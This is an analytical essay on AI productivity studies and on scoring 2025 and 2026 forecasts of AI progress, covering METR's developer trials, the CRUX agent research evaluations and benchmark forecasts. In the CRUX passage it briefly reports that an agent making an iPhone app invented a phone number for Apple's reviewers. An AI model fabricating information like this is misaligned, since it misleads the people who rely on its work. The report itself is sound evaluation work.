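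Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

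The coin flip stopped developers from using AI only on the tasks that suited it. Listing the tasks also set in advance what counted as output. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or changes submitted, and both can rise when AI writes wordier code or a programmer splits one job into several.

METR also collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts. The table applies everyone's percentages to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

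| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the developers 19% slower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The interval only just excludes zero, so the trial is moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but much stronger evidence that the forecasts were wrong. Calculating the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) from the interval on a logarithmic scale puts the result about 2.2 standard errors from no effect, 5.7 from the developers' forecast and more than eight from the experts' forecasts.

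### What the forecasts added

The economists and machine learning experts had read a detailed description of the projects and the study before they predicted a time saving of almost 40%. An optimist could still argue that nobody should have expected AI to help programmers who already knew their code so well, but people often say after a surprising result that they had expected it. If METR had asked the experts only afterwards, some would probably have remembered expecting a smaller saving, as Tetlock's experts did.

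The developers' forecasts also improved the measurement. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, and in the raw data they took 34% longer. Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to correct for difficulty, which reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%. They could use the forecasts this way because the developers had made them before the coin flip.

Developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

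The forecasts are a limited test of the wider dispute. METR grouped the experts by profession, so the averages don't show whether optimists or sceptics forecast more accurately. The forecasts were also single figures without probabilities, so nobody can work out how surprised each expert should have been by the result.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Unfamiliarity with Cursor is a less convincing explanation, because developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount.

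These explanations don't rule out AI helping elsewhere. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects, and that better models might soon speed up even these developers.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that both groups now seemed faster with AI, although both confidence intervals include zero.

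| Developers | AI tools | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

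Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI would save her 3 hours out of 20, or 15%. If she keeps two of those three tasks out of the study, it would cover only eight tasks and measure a saving of 1 hour out of 16, or about 6%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up. That is plausible, but it assumes that gains are largest for the people and tasks where expectations are highest. In the first trial, developers' expectations of AI were wrong on average, so a programmer who refuses to work without it may be mistaken about how much it helps. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each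 task took.

METR is considering several new designs. People might agree to give up AI for a few days if the experiments were shorter and better paid. If METR set the tasks itself, developers couldn't choose them, but the tasks would be less like real work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the study would need more developers to detect the same effect.

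METR has also tried methods that need no comparison group. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated that the agent cut the time spent on the recorded tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The author calls this a soft upper bound on the true gain, since people choose to give AI the tasks it does quickly.

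METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking how much time AI saved them and how much more value they created with it. The two can differ widely. Suppose AI builds a chart in one hour that would have taken a researcher ten. The time saving is tenfold, but she might never have made the chart by hand, and it might be worth only two hours of her time. Respondents reported that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*.

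The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how much people could exaggerate in such answers. Developers thought AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been without AI, but they had actually taken 119%, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If respondents in 2026 exaggerated as much, a reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times would really be 0.94 to 1.34 times, which ranges from a small loss to a gain of a third. There is no particular reason to expect the same error with better tools and a different question, but an error of that size would be large enough to change the conclusion.

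### One company's target

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. He measured output by the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to check) that each engineer completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

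The company reached its target in the tenth month, when pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. He and colleagues estimate that AI caused only part of this increase. They compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two alternative methods gave only 1.14 and 1.18, neither clearly distinguishable from no effect. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly attribute gains from heavier AI use to the passage of time. They may be right, but developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

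The evidence suggests that developers did not submit smaller pull requests, even though a target based on counting them rewarded doing so. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and output rose when each developer started using AI instead of when the target was announced. None of this measures how useful the extra code was.

With more code to check, each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not reveal code that is merely hard to maintain.

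He and colleagues also provide some support for METR's explanation of the 2025 slowdown, that AI helps less with old and complex code. The company's output rose by 44% in code collections created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. METR's second study is slight evidence against the explanation, since its new recruits gained less than the original developers despite working on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. But its intervals overlap and its sample is biased, so the company's data are stronger evidence.

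The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged staff to experiment, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound on what a typical firm would get. That is a reasonable guess for the tools of early 2026, but later tools could bring typical firms larger gains.

### More code, fewer releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happens to the extra code, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: software that completes a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

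| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at each stage closer to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means extra code is a poor replacement for that effort.

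In a simplified version of their model with one stage, where code *X* and human effort *H* matter equally and both start at 1, output is

*Y* = (0.5 × *X*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Even unlimited code could not raise output by more than 26%, because the part of the work that hasn't sped up limits the total, as in Amdahl's law.

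Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

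The studies suggest why someone can be right that AI has transformed a task but wrong that it has transformed a firm or the economy. METR's trial measured how long experts took over single tasks. A study by He and colleagues measured the output of one firm's developers and found that the work of checking that output had moved to other people and machines. Demirer and colleagues found that a 180% gain in commits shrank to a 30% gain in finished products. None of the studies measured the software's value to its users, which is closer to what national productivity statistics are meant to measure. People also use generative AI more in software than in any other field, so its effects elsewhere could be smaller.

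These results do little to distinguish between the two views in the previous section. If releases and app use had grown as fast as code, that would have been strong evidence against AI as Normal Technology, which holds that people and organisations limit each stage. But AI 2027 also expects extra code to have diminishing value, even inside an AI company. If the shrinking gains were 90% likely on the normal view and 70% likely on AI 2027, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.3 in favour of the normal view. The 2025 slowdown counts most clearly against people who had forecast a speed-up, whatever they expected in the longer run.

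### Setting AI an unpublished research question

Programming is only part of research, so a test of whether AI can improve itself also has to cover the rest. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, belong to a group that has tried to build such a test. The group, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), also includes Helen Toner, who led the workshop report on automated research, and staff of the UK's AI Security Institute. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's approach, which is to give agents a few long, messy, real tasks and study closely what they do.

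In the group's first test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed help once, when it forgot where some login details were. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The test cost about $1,000, $25 of it for developing the app.

In testing AI research, CRUX wanted to avoid the weaknesses of the two usual methods. Benchmarks need a score that a computer can calculate, which rules out open-ended questions. Sending AI-written papers to a conference allows such questions, but peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9^20).

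In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose "shadow evaluations" instead. An agent gets the main question of a good paper that is not yet published, so it cannot have seen the answer in training or find it online. The researchers who spent months on that question for the original paper then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

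The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first paper's question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by directly changing its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The second's was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for analysing tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. It could search the web, run experiments and consult AI reviewers.

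### Why the authors rejected both papers

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1. The personality agent had picked five traits by hand without a good reason. It trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which could overstate its control over the model. The alarm agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

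Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of resources doesn't explain these failures. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again with a better idea.

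Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors had recorded what they expected.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The authors rate a paper at least a "weak accept" | Median probability 30% | No |
| The agent takes shortcuts a skilled researcher would not | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
| The agent gets stuck in errors it cannot resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | No, apart from one software bug |
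| The agent reports results selectively | 7 of 11 expected it | The team found no evidence of it |

The coauthors were roughly right about the research and too pessimistic about the engineering. The record of that error is useful, because without it they could have called the engineering unsurprising. One coauthor gave a "weak accept" a 95% probability and got a Brier score of 0.90, while the median forecast scored 0.09.

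A second forecast was harder to score because it depended on what counts as impressing a reviewer. The coauthors gave a median probability of 60% that an agent would meet a "moderate" standard, by answering the question in a novel and defensible way or in a way that impressed the reviewer. The authors liked the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting, but did not think the agents had answered the questions.

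### What two papers can show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each paper would fail both times in 49% of such experiments, and even one with a 77% chance would do so about 5% of the time. The papers' very low marks are stronger evidence than the number of failures, since neither paper came close to acceptance. The team also repeated the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had similar problems but spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

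The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The team published the reviews, which reduces this worry. To reduce it further, the team could give a few human researchers the same question and six days, then have outside experts grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them. If the human papers also scored 1 or 2, the time limit would explain much of the result.

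Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team think runaway self-improvement is unlikely to be imminent, a view that could have affected their choice of questions and their reading of the logs. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks after the paper came out, so the results may already be out of date.

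An acceptance would have favoured AI 2027 and put progress ahead of its schedule, since the AI in its scenario does not design and run experiments almost as well as top experts until January 2027. The rejections favour AI as Normal Technology only a little, because both views allow for an AI in mid-2026 that can do the engineering but lacks judgement. The two views disagree about how long AI will lack that judgement. Supporters of AI 2027 could also argue that AI companies mostly need better scores on measurable goals, which agents already pursue well. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research.

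The team plans more tests with stronger models and has invited its critics to join as adversarial collaborators. Suppose both sides agreed on ten new papers for mid-2027, and AI 2027's supporters gave each a 50% chance of acceptance while the normal-technology side gave 10%. Two rejections would favour the normal-technology view by (0.9 / 0.5)², or about 3 to 1, and ten by more than 350 to 1, if the outcomes were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, because the same weakness in a model could cause all ten rejections. The AI 2027 team has pushed back its forecast dates since 2025, so it would have to state new probabilities before the agents started work.

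## Forecasts of 2025 and 2026 scored against what happened

Besides the CRUX study's coauthors, who made forecasts about one experiment, thousands of people made forecasts about AI in general for 2025 and 2026, and some of these can now be scored. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and writes about AI, tried to do this in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He argues that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He thinks the heads of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, and only by a little. Much of his evidence comes from a forecasting panel he belongs to.

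### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute launched that panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions, so the institute can compare the groups. Each monthly survey has five or six questions. The institute plans to run the panel for at least three years and to repeat some questions annually to see whose views change.

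For some questions, forecasters give the probability of an event, which the institute scores with the Brier score. For others, they give a single estimate. For most questions about quantities, they give three numbers that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Accurate forecasts can win prizes. If no data exist when a question falls due, the panel estimates the true value.

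About 28% of the people who agreed to take part had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those the institute invited, and 8% worked at a top AI company, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for these differences, and their main results hardly changed.

The LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, meaning AI that matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. The average answer was 23%. Murphy and colleagues report this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, a figure that has been widely quoted, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the share of panellists choosing "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" whatever happens, because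 enthusiasts always will, could still put the chance of rapid progress at 1%.

### Todd's figures and their sources

The table compares median forecasts with later results. Annualised revenue is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% in September 2026 |
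| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | Experts: 4% in 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

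**Mathematics.** Todd gives a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* confirms this, reporting 40.7%. The 94% for September 2026 is Todd's figure. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model can't get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so the corrections may account for part of the rise. The experts' forecast was still far too low, since it was for the end of 2030.

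**Programming.** Todd says AI scored 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports 33%, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored soon after the survey closed in December. Even at the lower figure, AI reached the experts' forecast for 2030 almost immediately. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and the experts' 14% forecast for 2026 means about two. Before GPT-5.2, the best four models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them.

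**Length of tasks.** METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Todd writes that most people expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026 and that it did so in April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May. With almost eight months of the year left, that was above the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 (3 hours) but below those of the experts (3.4) and superforecasters (3.5). The survey ran until 11 May, so some respondents may have seen the result before answering.

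The experts' forecast implied that progress would slow. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so reaching 3.4 hours by December would take 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every 7.1 months. METR had measured a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but a much shorter one since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the recent doubling time for the 80% horizon at 4.2 months. At that rate the horizon would double twice by the end of the year, to 6 hours, which is what Todd had forecast. He says his earlier forecasts were too low because he had often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one.

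**Use at work.** The institute showed panellists a starting figure of 2% of US work hours assisted by AI for late 2024, and they expected it to double to 4% in 2025, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market based on the LEAP question. The researchers who produced the starting figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If Todd's 5.7% is comparable, use grew by about 40% from that midpoint. The panellists therefore underestimated the level of AI use but overestimated its growth, because their starting figure was probably too low.

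**Revenue.** Todd's figure of $100 billion fits other reports. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion the same month.

### Scoring a quantity

The Brier score is for events that either happen or don't, so it doesn't fit outcomes such as a revenue figure or a test score. One alternative is to check how often outcomes fall within a forecaster's ranges. The range from the 25th to the 75th percentile should contain half of them. Three of the five formal forecasts in Todd's review fell within his interval, and two were much too low. If he means LEAP's ranges, three out of five is about what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect, but five forecasts are too few to establish much.

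Counting hits also rewards forecasters for making their ranges too wide or too narrow until half the outcomes fall inside. LEAP therefore uses quantile loss, which scores each of the three numbers separately. For a forecast *q* of the percentile *τ* (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) and an outcome *y*, the loss is

*τ* × (*y* − *q*) if the outcome is above the forecast, and

(1 − *τ*) × (*q* − *y*) if it is below.

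Lower is better. Suppose two people had forecast the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025, which was about 41%.

| | Nora's forecast | Nora's loss | Omar's forecast | Omar's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 20% | 0.25 × 21 = 5.25 | 20% | 0.25 × 21 = 5.25 |
| 50th percentile | 25% | 0.50 × 16 = 8.00 | 35% | 0.50 × 6 = 3.00 |
| 75th percentile | 30% | 0.75 × 11 = 8.25 | 55% | 0.25 × 14 = 3.50 |
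| Total | | 21.50 | | 11.75 |

Nora's largest loss is on her 75th percentile, because she gave only a 25% chance to a score above 30%. If the score had been 25%, her total loss would have been 2.5 and Omar's 13.75, because a narrow range produces a lower loss than a wide one when it contains the result.

Forecasters do best under this rule when they report what they believe. If Omar raises his 75th percentile by one point, his loss rises by 0.25 when the outcome is below it and falls by 0.75 when the outcome is above. These changes balance on average when the outcome is three times as likely to be below as above, which is what a 75th percentile means. The losses are in the units of the question, so the institute has to rescale them before combining losses from a forecast in dollars with losses from one in percentage points.

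### Why percentage points mislead

Todd made a mistake about benchmarks that many forecasters probably shared. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but he now considers it the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. This rule of doubling works for low scores but breaks down higher up, since no model can double a score of 60%. Log-odds work across the whole range:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of problems solved. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71, one from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, and one from 80% to 90% also adds 0.81. By contrast, going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the top. If the curve is logistic, the most common S-shape, log-odds turn it into a straight line that forecasters can extend.

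The scale also makes errors easier to compare. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, collected forecasts for the end of the year from 421 people. Epoch AI published the results, and the table adds the errors in log-odds for the four benchmarks scored as percentages. A minus sign means the median forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
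|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 | +0.55 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | −0.57 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | −20.0 | −1.03 |

The forecasters did much better on SWE-bench than on OSWorld in percentage points, but equally well on both in log-odds, because each percentage point is harder to gain near the top of the scale.

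Log-odds become unreliable when a benchmark contains faulty problems. The difference between 94% and 97% is 0.72 in log-odds, about the same as between 2% and 4%, but a few wrong answer keys may account for it. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Verified and found faulty tests in about 16% of the benchmark, so the 88% forecast may have been higher than a model could legitimately score.

### The survey of AI researchers

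In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, the respondents' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem was about 2054. He means problems like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025.

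LEAP's experts expected this to happen much sooner. In mid-2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Some of the difference probably comes from the wording, since helping is easier than solving a problem alone.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians may need years to confirm the solution. If they confirm it, LEAP's median expert will get a Brier score of 0.64 for the 2030 forecast, and Todd, who gave the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027, will get 0.86. The researchers' median date will be 28 years too late.

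If the proof is wrong, the survey's estimate could still be right as worded. But Todd also cites hundreds of less famous open problems that OpenAI says the same model has solved, so the researchers probably underestimated AI's mathematical ability even if it has solved none of the famous ones.

### What company leaders and sceptics predicted

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives company leaders a much worse record than Todd does. By September 2026 the website had settled five forecasts, counting one as correct and four as wrong. These verdicts need independent checking because the site is anonymous and uses two AI models to check them.

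| Forecast | The site's verdict | Problem with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will outperform radiologists within five years | Wrong | The site judged it by the number of radiologists |
| Elon Musk, December 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Wrong | None that matters |
| Dario Amodei: AI will write 90% of code by the end of 2025 | Wrong | Little, even if "code" means only his own company's |
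| Sam Altman: AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 | Wrong | "Join the workforce" has no threshold |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky: AI will win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | Correct | He had given it a probability of about 16% |

Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, predicted how well AI would read scans and also told hospitals to stop training radiologists. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, which shows that his advice was bad but not how well AI reads scans.

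The forecast by Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was wrong by any reasonable standard, but less badly than critics thought. One LEAP expert called it a "fantastic dud". In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The figure is one company's account of its own work, and five months after the deadline it was still below the 90% Amodei had forecast.

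Other forecasts by company leaders are still open. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Altman predicted AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in five to ten years. It is hard to set scoring criteria for these forecasts in advance because the three men have not agreed on what would count as fulfilling them.

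Marcus, a sceptic, counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, including that AGI would not arrive and that AI agents would remain unreliable. Many of these were safe predictions, like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, because anyone who expected little change would have agreed with them. They were still worth making when Musk was predicting the opposite. Marcus's worst miss was on mathematics. Todd says that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs, in July 2025, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

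For 2026 Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive, that household robots would be mostly demonstrations, and that AI would become an issue in the American midterm elections. His prediction that 2025 would be the peak of the AI bubble looks doubtful, because Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. But he gave no date for the fall in valuations, so the prediction can't be scored as wrong yet.

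### Output and jobs

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd writes that they were right. He himself wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". LEAP's median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with the 6.8% implied by the recent trend. A quarter of the experts expected a loss of more than 4%. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment was still below 5% more than a year later, but the period he gave runs until 2030.

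The claim that little has happened needs two qualifications. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Building AI has also affected output, even if using it has not. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025, mainly through spending on equipment and software.

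AI companies' revenue can grow quickly while the economy stays normal. The United States produces about $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so even if all $100 billion of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue came from American customers, it would equal only 0.3% of that. If those customers gained three times what they paid, the benefit would be about 1% of output, spread over several years.

An accurate forecast of little economic effect doesn't show that the forecaster understood AI, since someone who expected weak models would have made the same forecast. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will come. Surprising benchmark results do little to resolve the disagreement about effects.

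### Grading a scenario by its pace

Scenarios such as AI 2027 are harder to score because they describe one sequence of events without giving each event a probability. Almost any detailed scenario will get some dates wrong, so marking each event true or false would make one that was slightly late look as bad as one that was completely mistaken.

The scenario's authors instead estimate how fast the world is moving compared with the story:

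pace = time the scenario allowed / time the change took

If the scenario allowed 12 months for an advance that took 16, actual progress was 12 / 16 = 75% of the scenario's pace. The same method works for numbers such as benchmark scores. If the actual score at month 16 equals the scenario's score for month 12, the pace is again 75%.

In the autumn of 2026, Todd estimated that overall progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace AI 2027 had forecast, and called AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts. That average hides an underestimate of revenue. AI 2027 forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then.

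If progress continued at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, the later dates would slip by months rather than decades. In the scenario, AI that outperforms every human at AI research arrives in September 2027, 29 months after publication. At 90% of the pace this would take 32 months, until December 2027, and at 70% it would take 41 months, until September 2028. But a constant pace is a large assumption, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. If that doesn't happen, progress could stay close to the scenario for two years and then fall far behind.

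The forecasters' median dates were later than the scenario's, so a pace below 100% is not evidence that they were too optimistic. During 2025 they moved those dates even later. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that their timelines have since become slightly shorter and that they are somewhat more confident. Their model predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which they define as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

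Pace grading can also put optimists and sceptics on one scale. Todd suggests that if a company leader says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18. Progress would then run at between 33% and 100% of the predicted pace, so the leaders' dates would be wrong by a factor of three at worst. LEAP's experts made a larger error in the other direction on FrontierMath. In the summer of 2025 they expected AI to take about 65 months to reach 75%, but it took no more than about 14, which is over 460% of the pace they predicted. Todd's rule does have exceptions, including Musk's forecast for 2025.

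### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd's examples are less independent than they look. Models that improve at mathematics usually improve at programming and long software tasks too. If every pair among five questions has a correlation of 0.8, the five carry about as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent questions. Someone who expected general progress to slow down would get all five wrong through one mistake. The same problem affected the four AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament.

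Reviewing forecasts before their target date also biases the results towards underestimates. Most of these quantities record the best score so far, so they can only go up. A forecast for 2030 can therefore be proved too low in 2026, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. Suppose that ten of twenty such forecasts will turn out too low and ten too high. If AI has already passed four of the low ones by late 2026, a reviewer will count four underestimates and no overestimates. Todd's FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench examples both have this problem, although the size of the errors is still informative.

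People also choose which forecasts to revisit. Todd's record is less one-sided than his headline. He judges about three of the informal predictions in his March 2025 article to be on track and three or four to be too slow.

The AI Digest survey avoids two of these problems, because its organisers chose the questions in advance and gave them all the same deadline, the end of 2025. Its results don't fit the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI. The median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, but too low for OSWorld and Cybench and too high for SWE-bench. Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

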